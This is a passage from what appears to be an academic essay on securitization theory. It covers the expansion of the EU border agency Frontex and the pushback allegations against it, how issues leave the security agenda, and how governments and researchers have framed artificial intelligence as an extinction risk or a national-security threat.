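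A declared emergency cannot explain the rest of the table. The budget grew about fifteenfold between 2005 and 2009, before any such emergency. It more than doubled between 2015 and 2019 while recorded crossings fell by 92%, and governments agreed to create the standing corps in a year with fewer crossings than 2014. One exception, not shown in the table, is the extra money Frontex received in 2011, when people fled the uprisings in North Africa. Its budget fell back in 2012.

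Sarah Léonard (2011) examined the agency's daily work in *FRONTEX and the Securitization of Migrants through Practices*, a version of an article she had published the year before. In her view, EU officials had already securitized migration before Frontex existed, and she asked whether the agency kept this going. She counted an activity as a securitizing practice if governments usually used it against recognized security threats or if it was out of the ordinary for migration policy. She examined the six tasks in the 2004 regulation and concluded that all of them qualified.

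Her examples are often persuasive. Naval patrols had traditionally dealt with military attack, piracy and drug smuggling, and some of the forces that joined them, such as Spain's Guardia Civil, had a semi-military status. Frontex called its information "intelligence", and in 2009 it opened a situation centre like those NATO used to monitor military threats. When she wrote, governments had used the rapid teams only once, in Greece in 2010, but guards had held four training courses for them in 2009 alone, where they practised treating the arrival of migrants as a possible emergency.

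However, the test is too easy to pass, because Frontex was the first agency of its kind and almost anything it did was out of the ordinary. Léonard counts joint return flights partly because no group of states had ever coordinated deportations with such sophistication, but states can share planes in a new way without presenting the passengers as dangerous. She also infers the message from the activity, without asking guards, voters or migrants how they understood it.

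An explanation based on routine practice fits Frontex's steady growth before 2009 and after 2016, but it fits poorly between 2009 and 2014, when recorded crossings nearly tripled and the budget hardly changed. Much of the EU was cutting public spending then, which suggests that governments kept firm control of the agency. This seems consistent with Léonard's description of Frontex as a rather weak actor that depended on member states for its powers and on the European Parliament for money. She warned critics against treating it as an important securitizing actor in its own right.

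Neal (2009) argued in *Securitization and Risk at the EU Border* that Frontex resulted from the failure of securitization. After September 2001, EU institutions tried to link terrorism to migration and borders, but in his view these links did not produce the agency. Neal proposed risk as an alternative to the logic of exception. An agency that manages risk does not need an enemy or a deadline. It estimates where people may cross and how well local guards would cope, then moves resources accordingly, and it can do this indefinitely.

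Neal and Léonard disagree more about what to call Frontex's practices than about what the agency does. Léonard accepts that a researcher with a narrower definition of security might see only a risk approach in the practices she lists. They differ more on the agency's origins. Léonard gives three reasons for closer cooperation on borders: migration, the 2001 attacks, and doubts about the border controls of the countries due to join the EU in 2004. Both could be right if the attacks helped to put borders on the agenda but did not persuade governments to hand over exceptional powers.

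Institutional compromise, which Léonard documented in 2009, explains the size and pace of Frontex's growth better than risk does. According to Schwäbische Zeitung's 2018 report *Pläne sehen Aufstockung von Frontex auf 10.000 Mann vor*, the Commission wanted to expand the force from 1,500 to 10,000 within two years. Governments and the European Parliament accepted the number but moved the date to 2027, and in March 2025 the force was still well below the 8,000 planned for that year. To explain why each bargain left Frontex larger than before, a researcher also needs to consider the crisis of 2015 and the agency's accumulated routines.

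The mismatch between Frontex's funding and the number of crossings does not prove waste. Frontex may need to maintain capacity even in years with few crossings, and stronger controls may be one reason that fewer people cross. But agreements with Turkey, Libya and Tunisia also reduced crossings, and the table does not separate their effect from that of Frontex.

### Pushbacks, auditors and judges

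As Frontex took on more work at the border, it became harder to say who was responsible when something went wrong. The worst allegations concern pushbacks, in which guards force people back across a border without letting them ask for asylum. From 2020, journalists and aid groups collected evidence that the Greek coast guard was leaving people adrift in an area of the Aegean Sea where Frontex was operating.

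The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, finished its report on Frontex in February 2022. It found that Frontex managers had known of apparent pushbacks and had kept some cases from the agency's own fundamental rights officer. They had also moved a surveillance plane out of the area, partly so that its crew would not record more incidents. Frontex had also helped pay for Greek vessels suspected of taking part in pushbacks. The agency's director, Fabrice Leggeri, resigned that April. The report became public only when the media leaked it in October. PICUM (2025), a network of organizations that defend undocumented migrants, includes it in a longer list of alleged violations.

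These findings are a problem for the argument that Frontex only coordinates. If managers had a plane overhead and moved it, they made their own choice, whoever commanded the boats below. The findings also suggest one way routine can protect an abuse. Officials could classify an incident so that the person responsible for rights never saw it, without anyone having to suspend the right to asylum.

EU judges at first accepted that responsibility lay with the member states. In September 2023 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected a claim by a Syrian family whom Greece and Frontex had flown to Turkey in 2016 even though they had asked for asylum, reasoning that only governments decide whom to return. In December 2025 the Court of Justice overturned this judgment and held that Frontex has its own duties in a joint return operation. On the same day it ruled for Alaa Hamoudi,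 a Syrian who says that Greek officers pushed him back in 2020 while a Frontex plane flew overhead. The General Court had found his evidence insufficient, but the Court of Justice held that judges must take into account how hard it is for people in his position to collect proof. It sent both cases back to the General Court without deciding whether Frontex owed compensation.

In June 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that Frontex had not been effective enough in helping member states manage the external border. It also doubted that the agency could carry out the larger role it had just received. Governments and the European Parliament had approved the expansion to 10,000 officers without an assessment of its likely effects. Three years later, according to The Brussels Times, Frontex had still not followed some of the auditors' recommendations. The auditors'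 doubts make it harder to assume that more officers will solve the problem, though supporters of a larger agency could reply that a body short of trained staff was bound to perform poorly.

### The plan for 30,000 officers

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed another regulation. The corps would have 6,000 officers of its own, 7,000 on loan from member states and a reserve of 17,000 who would work as national guards until a crisis. Internazionale's *Più potere a Frontex* (2026) reports that the expansion would take two EU budget periods, until 2041. A quick reaction force could reach a border within 24 hours. It would go only where a government asked for it and stay at most a month, according to Infobae's *Bruselas pide que Frontex ayude a expulsiones dentro y fuera* (2026).

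Frontex would also help deport people from one non-EU country to another, including from the return centres that five governments hope to open abroad. A new online centre would monitor public social media posts for signs of movement towards the border. Biselli (2026) reports in *Neue Digitalbefugnisse für Frontex* that platforms would have to prioritise the agency's reports of illegal content. She also reports that 28 civil society groups have objected to the online powers, which they say endanger the rights of both citizens and foreigners.

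The Commission's best argument comes from Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast with a little over 80,000 inhabitants. More than 72,000 people arrived there from Morocco in late July 2026, though most later left. No local force could have managed that alone, and the Commission argues that a shared reserve gives each country access to resources it could not afford to keep for itself. Antena 3's *UE vrea să consolideze paza la frontiere* shows that the Commission had also made a broader case the year before, tying the 30,000 officers to hybrid attacks, organized crime and terrorism. Ceuta is a good reason for a quick reaction force but a weaker one for tripling the corps, since the Commission had settled on that number two years before the arrivals.

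As with MI5 and the Pentagon, the order of events helps show who wanted the new mission. Early in 2024 the Commission reviewed the 2019 regulation and saw no immediate need to revise it, according to Statewatch's *Frontex mandate review 2026*. In July its president, Ursula von der Leyen, who was seeking a second term, put the figure of 30,000 in her political guidelines. But member states wanted to discuss the agency's tasks before its size, according to the Council of the EU's *The future of Frontex* (2025), a note by the Danish government when it chaired their meetings. Agence Europe's *Member States still see no added value or operational need* quotes a finding that most of them saw no operational need for a significantly larger corps.

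When reporters asked Magnus Brunner, the migration commissioner, about the huge expansion of staff and budget, he said member states had requested it. If he meant the new plan, that is hard to reconcile with the Danish note, although Ceuta may have changed some minds in between. Governments were much keener on deportations. The Council of the EU's *The future of Frontex* (2026) reports that they agreed Frontex should help with returns between non-EU countries, a power negotiators had removed from the 2019 law. They were divided over whether it should also deal with drones and undersea sabotage.

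The agency was also preparing for a larger role. In 2025 it announced a quick reaction force drawn from the existing corps and planned to launch the first part early in 2026, months before the Commission proposed to write such a force into law. Frontex said the force would also serve at summits and sports events. *European Union set to reform Frontex again in 2026* (Vasques and Genovese, 2025) reports that the agency's director, Hans Leijtens, told Euronews that Frontex began as something like an information centre and acquired executive powers only in 2019. The reaction force supports the view that practice can come before law, but it does not show that the agency invented the demand. Frontex already had the officers, and any border service could sensibly want a faster way to deploy them.

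The proposal would also narrow the work of the agency's internal rights watchdog and send complaints to national authorities, according to The Straits Times' *EU Commission proposes expanding powers of border police force*. In a case like the Greek pushbacks, a complaint might therefore go to the country whose officers were accused. Brunner has told members of the European Parliament that Frontex's duty to respect fundamental rights will not change. According to UA.News' *Frontex may assist deportations via hubs outside EU*, he also said Frontex would help with deportations from a non-EU country only under an agreement Parliament had approved. That safeguard applies before an operation begins, so it gives less help to someone with a complaint afterwards.

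By late November 2026 neither Parliament nor the member states had agreed to the new law. If earlier negotiations are a guide, they will probably trim and delay it. The Commission wants €11.8 billion for Frontex between 2028 and 2034, about twice the present amount of almost €6 billion. CILIP's *Frontex soll mehr Personal und neue Befugnisse erhalten* (2026) reports that the Irish government, which was chairing the member states' talks, wanted to cap the figure at €8.9 billion, which would still be an increase of about half.

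## How issues leave the security agenda, and why they often stay

Frontex, the EU's border agency, gained powers with every major regulation after 2004. Securitization theory also allows for the opposite, desecuritization, in which an issue leaves the security agenda. Wæver complained in 1995 that few scholars were working on it, although he suspected it would be more effective than securitizing more problems.

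### Different ways out

Wæver later set out three options, summarized in *Strategies of Desecuritization* (Fako, 2012). People can avoid describing an issue as a security matter in the first place. They can respond to a threat without starting a spiral in which each side's precautions frighten the other. Or they can move the issue back into normal politics. In the invented republic, the prime minister could have treated the drought as a question of farm incomes from the start. After sending in the soldiers, she could have kept them away from the frontier so that a neighbouring country did not mobilize its army. She could also have returned the wells to the permit office.

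Fako doubts that avoiding security language or preventing a spiral counts as desecuritization. If nobody has called the drought a threat, it cannot return to ordinary politics because it never left, and a threat that officials manage calmly is still a threat. This is right by definition, but calm management can make a later return easier. If the neighbour's army stays in its barracks, the prime minister has one less reason to keep hers at the wells.

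In 1995 Jef Huysmans proposed three strategies for taking issues off the security agenda, mainly with migrants in mind. Galbreath and McEvoy (2012), in *European Organizations and Minority Rights in Europe*, describe one of them, the objectivist strategy, as setting the record straight about whether a threat exists. American officials did this with the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that John F. Kennedy had campaigned on in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles, and the Pentagon soon said publicly that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The correction refuted one claim about the Soviet Union but did not change the belief that the Soviets put the United States in mortal danger.

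A constructivist strategy is to try to understand how an issue became a security matter, so that the people handling it can step back. The Senate committee that Frank Church led in 1975 and 1976 did something similar when it traced how the FBI had come to treat Martin Luther King and lawful protest groups as dangers to the country. In 1976 the attorney general, Edward Levi, issued guidelines that restricted such investigations.

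Huysmans preferred a deconstructivist strategy, which breaks up the single category of "migrant". Someone who has crossed a border is also a woman, a worker or a mother, as many citizens are, and people find it harder to fear her once they see her in those ways. Spain's 2005 legalization came close to this in practice, because most applicants had to show a job contract and so dealt with the state as workers. Huysmans recognized, as Fako notes, that if people keep dividing identities, no shared identity remains on which to build a political community.

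Another possibility is to move an issue out of public debate. In 1989 a school in Creil, north of Paris, expelled two girls for wearing Islamic headscarves, and the decision grew into a two-month national argument about secularism and French identity. Virginie Guiraudon concluded from cases like this that migrants' rights fare better in courts and ministries than in open debate. Huysmans, in *The Politics of Insecurity*, replies that security professionals already have great influence in these less public settings, and that technical committees did much to securitize migration in Europe. Courts are probably a safer choice than ministries, since judges have to hear the migrant's side.

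### Détente and the collapse of 1989

Wæver's main example of desecuritization is détente, the easing of tension between the Western and Soviet blocs in the 1970s and 1980s. Western governments worried mostly about Soviet missiles and armies, because nobody expected Western societies to collapse from within. Eastern European governments feared their own citizens, so pressing them for change risked giving them a pretext for a crackdown.

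Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974, began by reassuring the Eastern bloc governments. His policy, in a phrase Wæver quotes, was "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo". West Germany signed treaties accepting the borders left by the Second World War, and in 1972 it agreed to deal with East Germany as a separate state. An East German government that no longer had to fear for its borders would have a weaker excuse for treating visitors from West Germany as subversives.

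In 1975 thirty-five governments signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet bloc gained recognition of Europe's frontiers and in return made commitments on human rights, family visits and the flow of information. For years afterwards diplomats argued about which contacts were normal and which were interference in a country's domestic affairs. Wæver interprets these arguments as bargaining over how far Eastern governments could go in claiming that security was at stake. He calls the results "negotiated limitations" on such claims. The German peace researcher Egbert Jahn described the aim as turning threats into challenges that governments could handle by ordinary means.

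Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2012) shows that in the late 1980s Wæver thought the East-West conflict could only be managed, and that governments should not directly support opposition movements on the other side. This policy was hard on people who wanted faster change. A Polish trade unionist jailed under martial law in 1981 could reasonably have objected that it protected the regime that jailed him. Wæver's answer was that he respected the rulers' security interests for tactical reasons, without endorsing the rulers.

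The changes of 1989 came about differently. Eastern European governments had lacked public support for decades and their economies had been failing for years, so Wæver thought neither fact could explain why they fell when they did. In his view, the elites had changed. In earlier crises the party had sacrificed its old leader, a new one had called for order, and officials had rallied behind him. General Wojciech Jaruzelski, for example, became Poland's party leader in October 1981 and imposed martial law two months later. In 1989, according to Wæver, nobody at the centre wanted to make that call, and the officials who were supposed to carry out repression no longer accepted that security required it.

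East Germany mostly fits this account. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Nine days later the party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, with Egon Krenz, who promised reform. Krenz wanted the position, contrary to Wæver's claim that no one did, but he did not use it to call for order.

A simpler explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue these governments. Their leaders may have stopped invoking security because they could not enforce the claim, whatever they still believed. Romania helps test this explanation because Soviet troops had left it in 1958. In December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu's forces shot protesters on his orders, but his government fell within days when the army changed sides. In China that June, the leadership removed its dissenting general secretary, Zhao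 Ziyang, and enough of the party and army held together to crush the protests in Beijing. Both cases support Wæver's emphasis on elites, though Soviet policy probably explains why so many elites lost confidence in the same few months.

Détente's contribution is less certain. Wæver claims only that it softened Eastern societies and so made another kind of change possible. He admits that the collapse surprised him, though he had already written that security claims can fail.

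### Replacement, settlement and silence

Hansen sorts desecuritization into four forms. Détente is her model for *change through stabilization*, in which people stop using security language while the conflict remains in the background. This lasts only as long as both sides keep accommodating each other. Hungary and Slovakia had calmed their dispute over ethnic Hungarians in Slovakia, but it flared up again around 2011, when Hungary granted citizenship to thousands of ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries.

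*Replacement* occurs when one threat leaves the agenda and another takes its place. Bülent Aras and Rabia Polat found that Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran stopped being a security matter in the 2000s, while northern Iraq was becoming one. Andreas Behnke, following Schmitt, thinks a state will always find a replacement because it needs enemies to define its identity. Hansen leaves open whether this is true. Wæver's example, Europe's fear of its violent past, suggests that the replacement can be fairly harmless, since that fear gave Western Europeans a reason to cooperate with their neighbours.

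Hansen's term for settling the grievance behind a threat is *rearticulation*. In a 1987 speech at Murmansk, Gorbachev proposed taking non-military Arctic questions off the Soviet security agenda. The border between Denmark and Germany is a more complete case. The two sides fought over it in 1848–50 and 1864, a 1920 referendum divided the territory, and later policies protected the minority on each side. Few people now think about that border. Hansen warns against attributing such settlements to good sense, because Germany had just lost a world war when it accepted the referendum, and the Soviet Union was close to bankruptcy when Gorbachev spoke.

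*Silencing* removes people from the security agenda without helping them. Megan MacKenzie studied women who had fought in Sierra Leone's civil war. After the war, aid agencies and their local partners described them as victims, camp followers and sex slaves. Male fighters were still seen as a danger to the peace, so they received money and programmes to help them return to civilian life, which the women largely missed out on. Hansen thinks the theory has to be stretched to cover this case, because desecuritization normally means moving an issue into open debate. The case also counts against Wæver's preference for desecuritization, since the women would probably have been better off if donors had seen them as somewhat more of a threat.

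### Whether minority rights can leave the security agenda

Paul Roe argued in *Securitization and minority rights* (2004) that desecuritization may be "logically impossible" for some national minorities. Dandrifosse explains Roe's reasoning in *Securitization and Minority Rights*. Other people can come to see a migrant as a nurse or a neighbour without her losing anything she needs. But a national minority exists as a group only while its members remain distinct from the majority, and minority rights protect that distinctness. Successfully deconstructing it would remove the threat by removing the group. Roe therefore recommended managing the issue, with laws that protect the minority's identity and rules that bring its members into the country's political and economic life.

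Matti Jutila replied in 2006 that Roe had made security part of the definition of a minority. A group needs to be distinct to survive, but its neighbours need not fear it for that. Jutila proposed reworking the stories groups tell about themselves so that a person could be both Hungarian and Slovak. He thought desecuritization was always logically possible, though sometimes impossible in practice. Roe answered that his proposal and Jutila's were similar, because a government has to manage the groups' fears before anyone will listen to new stories.

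Jutila is right about the logic, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. The Danish minority in Germany has kept its own schools and political party, and hardly anyone in Germany regards it as a danger. Roe's advice about sequence is still sensible, because politicians who win votes by warning against a minority have little reason to start by telling a friendlier story about it. Fako agrees with Roe on sequence and extends the argument to Bosnia, where the 1995 peace agreement divided power among Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. Politicians there still talk about ethnic survival, but they do so in parliaments and elections. Fako counts this as desecuritization, while accepting that the same institutions have held back democracy.

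Outside organizations can also keep a minority on the security agenda while trying to protect it. Galbreath and McEvoy argue that the European Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) promoted minority rights chiefly to prevent regional instability, and protected minorities without giving them more power. In their view, this failed to desecuritize relations between minorities and majorities, and even helped to present minorities as a security problem.

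Kemp (2022), in *Politics and National Minorities*, discusses a similar criticism of the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities, whose 1992 mandate is to prevent tensions from developing into conflict. Kemp sees no contradiction in protecting minorities for the sake of both justice and security. Even if the High Commissioner acts from both motives, governments may still take an interest only in minorities that look capable of causing trouble.

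### Why security treatment persists

Arguing that something is not a threat keeps people discussing it as a possible threat. Huysmans saw this dilemma in any writing about security. He felt uneasy when a colleague planned to study whether the danger from migration was real or imagined, because either answer would discuss migrants as possible dangers instead of as workers or holders of rights. Hansen concludes that nobody can desecuritize an issue simply by declaring it safe. That claim seems too strong when the threat has a recognizable end. In May 2023 the World Health Organization declared that Covid-19 was no longer a global health emergency, which helped governments wind down their own remaining emergencies. Floyd's theory of just securitization even requires officials to make such announcements. The problem is worse for migrants or minorities, because each reassurance singles them out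 again.

Officials also expect more blame for an attack than for excessive caution. From 2002 the American government published a colour-coded estimate of the risk of terrorism. The scale had five levels, but in nine years the national level never fell to either of the lowest two. An official who lowered it shortly before an attack would have ended his career, and he could avoid that risk by leaving it alone. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that expire on a set date, so that nobody has to risk cancelling one.

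Precautions can also harm the public and the officials who back them. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare paralysing illness, and David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, lost his job. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. So fear of blame probably better explains why officials keep visible precautions against a frightening enemy than why they are cautious in general.

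Laws and organizations can outlast the alarm that produced them. In November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs, Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Parliament renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, then passed a permanent terrorism law in 2000, two years after the Northern Ireland peace agreement. By then police had built their working methods around the powers, and ministers could point to other kinds of terrorism. Hansen observes that once a security practice is established, nobody has to argue for it, which leaves opponents with no new claim to contest. An agency can also keep a power it no longer uses, as MI5 did with serious crime.

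Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a measure is still needed. Hansen points out that the public may be unable to demand an end to a securitization because officials can withhold the information that would prompt it to. After September 2001 the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public learned the details only in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order. The following January a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress voted to end the bulk collection in 2015. The programme took about twelve years to reach public debate and two more to end, so secrecy seems to have been the larger obstacle in this case.

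Governments sometimes keep emergency powers by citing a new threat. In 2020, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared an emergency over Covid-19 and ruled partly by decree. In May 2022, days before that emergency expired, it declared another over the war in Ukraine, and parliament then repeatedly extended the new emergency. Both threats were real, but the government kept its power to rule by decree almost without a break, even though a virus and a war call for quite different measures.

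### How often emergencies end

The United States offers the best-known evidence that emergencies rarely end. In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Renewal quickly became routine. At the start of 2026 about fifty emergencies were in force, and nearly half were more than ten years old. President Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The emergency over the spread of weapons of mass destruction was 31 years old, the one over Colombian drug traffickers 30, and the one over the September 2001 attacks 24.

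These figures overstate how much exceptional politics persists. Most of the fifty emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions, because a 1977 law lets the president freeze foreigners' assets only after declaring an emergency. The Iranian emergency has long been ordinary foreign policy, though it is still formally an emergency. This is also a form of persistence, and any later president can still use the powers, but few Americans notice the emergency.

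Many other emergencies have ended. Presidents have declared about ninety under the 1976 act, and about forty of them, a little under half, are over. The emergency over South Africa, which began in 1985, ended in 1991 as the country was dismantling apartheid, and the one over Syria ended in 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. Barack Obama ended the emergency over Myanmar in 2016, but Joe Biden declared a new one after the army seized power there in 2021. More of the ninety will eventually end, since some of those still in force are only a year or two old.

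Covid-19 is a much larger exception to the claim that reversal is rare. More than a hundred countries declared emergencies, and governments confined healthy people to their homes, closed schools and shut borders. Nearly all of these restrictions ended within about three years. In April 2023, Biden signed a congressional resolution ending the US national emergency, a month before he had planned to end it himself.

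One of the longest-lasting pandemic restrictions in the United States applied to migrants. In March 2020 the government began using a public health law, known as Title 42, to expel people at the border without hearing their asylum claims. The Centers for Disease Control decided in April 2022 that the measure was no longer necessary, but several states sued to keep it, and the courts left it in place until May 2023. Citizens who disliked lockdowns could vote against the politicians who imposed them, but the people expelled under Title 42 could not, which may help explain why measures against a whole population end sooner than measures against outsiders. The virus also became less deadly to a vaccinated public, which gave officials a reason to lift restrictions. They seldom have such a reason with terrorism.

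A rivalry between states can also end, as it did between Argentina and Brazil. In the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear programmes that could have led to weapons, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They settled a dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement the next year, while the generals were still in power. After civilian rule returned, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina and José Sarney of Brazil visited each other's once-secret enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries created a joint agency whose inspectors check nuclear material on both sides. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

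In Hansen's terms this was a rearticulation, because the two governments replaced suspicion with an institution that let each see what the other was doing. The change may have been easier than it looks, since many historians doubt that either government was racing to build a bomb, and the two countries had not fought a war against each other since 1852. The case is good evidence that governments can reverse a moderate securitization, but weaker evidence that enemies who have recently been killing each other can do the same.

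No one appears to have measured how often securitizations end. That would require a list of all of them, and scholars disagree about what counts as one. The nearest statistics concern formal states of emergency. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency. Their result concerns decline during emergencies rather than how often emergencies end, and countries already in trouble may be more likely to declare one.

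Without a count of how often issues leave the security agenda, the evidence depends on which cases scholars choose, and they tend to choose dramatic ones. They have written far more about the war on terror than about the Danish-German border. Successful desecuritization is also easy to overlook, because people stop talking about the issue and researchers have nothing new to quote. But dramatic endings such as 1989 attract attention too, so the choice of cases does not always make issues seem more persistent than they are.

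Counting only the emergencies in force today also exaggerates how often emergencies become permanent. If a country declares eleven emergencies every year, and ten of them end after twelve months while one never ends, about fifty will be in force after forty years, forty of them permanent. Someone who looked only at that list would conclude that four in five emergencies never end, although ten in eleven end after a year.

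For a sounder estimate, a researcher could collect every securitizing move made in one parliament over a few years, before finding out what became of them, and follow each for two decades. She would have to record separately when the security language stopped, when the law lapsed, and when the budget and staff were withdrawn, because these can happen many years apart.

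## How artificial intelligence became a security issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new enough subject that researchers can collect the security claims about it before anyone knows which will last. People often merge two of them. The extinction claim is that AI systems may destroy humanity or take control of its future. The national-security claim is that a rival state's lead in AI, or an attacker's use of it, endangers the nation. Both may be true, but they lead to nearly opposite advice. People who fear extinction usually want every company to slow down, including those in their own country, while people who fear a rival want their own country's companies to go faster.

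### Humanity and the nation

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the research behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems.

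The statement had much of what a securitizing move needs. Its signatories had scientific authority, and it compared AI with dangers people already feared. Its referent object was humanity, which made it an attempt at macrosecuritization, or securitization on a scale above the state. But it named no deadline or remedy. The signatories would have struggled to agree on a remedy, since some had called for a pause in AI development that March and others ran the companies developing AI.

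Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, partly accepted the claim in a speech that October. He said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet and Britain would not rush to regulate. He treated the threat as possible but not urgent, so he had no reason to ask for exceptional powers.

Later speakers proposed remedies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned about "loss of control" and asked the industry to pace its development of new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House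 accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. President Trump, who had the most power over American AI companies, rejected these warnings. He blamed "negative forces" for such concerns and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

He has been much more receptive to the national-security claim. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which draws on dozens of discussions with American national-security leaders, argues that the United States cannot stay secure on its present course. It recommends changing planning as much as the country did when it made deterrence a cornerstone of its defence. Officials make the same argument. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

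| | Extinction claim | National-security claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | AI researchers, campaign groups, some heads of AI companies | Presidents, ministers, defence and intelligence officials, some heads of AI companies |
| Referent object | Humanity | The nation, its armed forces and its infrastructure |
| Source of the danger | AI systems that nobody can control | Rival states, terrorists and criminals |
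| Audience | Governments, other scientists, the public in every country | Legislators, government agencies, domestic companies |
| Measures sought | Pauses, licences, international limits, a ban on superintelligence | Faster military use, export controls, secret testing, better protection against theft |

The same person can make both claims. Amodei signed the extinction statement and, two months later, told a Senate committee that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) cites his warning and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of existential catastrophe as examples of "national and global security threats". Grouping the two dangers makes some sense, because an uncontrolled system would also endanger the nation, and testing whether a model can break into computers is useful in either case. But measures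 against one danger can increase the other. If the United States builds more powerful systems to stay ahead of China, it may have less time to make them controllable.

Some people who describe AI as a national-security issue want only ordinary regulation, which parliaments pass without suspending normal rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report AI incidents, modelled on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and some biological research.

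The claim about rival states led to restrictions before the extinction statement. In October 2022 the Biden administration limited sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, and both parties in Congress largely supported it. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts limits on visas for Chinese AI researchers as another successful securitization. It argues that people resist threat claims about AI least when they have no direct experience to compare them with. The extinction claim is a problem for that argument, because it is as remote from experience as any and has produced few restrictions. Officials have also not always treated the chips as a matter of survival. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China if the government received 25% of the revenue.

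### Two institutes change their names

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The United States announced its own that week, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. Both set out to test new models for dangerous abilities, with the developers' agreement.

On 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would study risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which was largely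 true. Its staff had tested models for weapons knowledge and hacking ability from the start, and they continued to study how people might lose control of AI. Its partners changed more, and now included more police and defence officials.

The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, in effect accusing his predecessors of a dishonest securitizing move. Yet he also gave the centre national-security work, which was to test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

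Both governments dropped the word "safety", but for different reasons. Kyle wanted to emphasize security threats, whereas Lutnick mainly wanted to reassure companies that the centre would not regulate them. The choice of word can still influence which harms officials look for. "Safety" covers harm that a government's own systems might cause, such as a military program picking the wrong target, while "security" suggests an outside attacker. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that using safety work for national security has weakened the limits on acceptable risk. The new names alone are poor evidence of that, and staff numbers and lists of completed tests would be better.

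### Security language in China

Jinghan Zeng, in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), argued that the Chinese central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He said security language appeals because of old anxieties about falling behind in technology, the leadership's concern about keeping power, and rivalry with other great powers. Zeng thought the strategy could backfire because it encourages an inward-looking nationalism that conflicts with China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

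Securitization theory is hard to apply to China, because the government has few legal limits to escape. It does need effort from local officials with many other orders to carry out, and it can call AI a security matter to get them to put AI first, but this involves no obvious break with the rules. It is also hard to establish whether local governments and companies accepted that AI was a security matter. Local governments have written AI plans and companies have built laboratories, but subsidies and promotions gave them good reasons to do so whatever they believed about the threat.

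*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares China with the United States and the European Union. It finds that Chinese officials treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-led regulation. It also argues that securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda better than it explains what institutions then do.

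### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing it in May. Much of it concerns the government's own computers. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their cyber defences, and the Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share information about software weaknesses.

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the rules for AI developers. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, decides whether a model qualifies.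 He must first consult several other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement.

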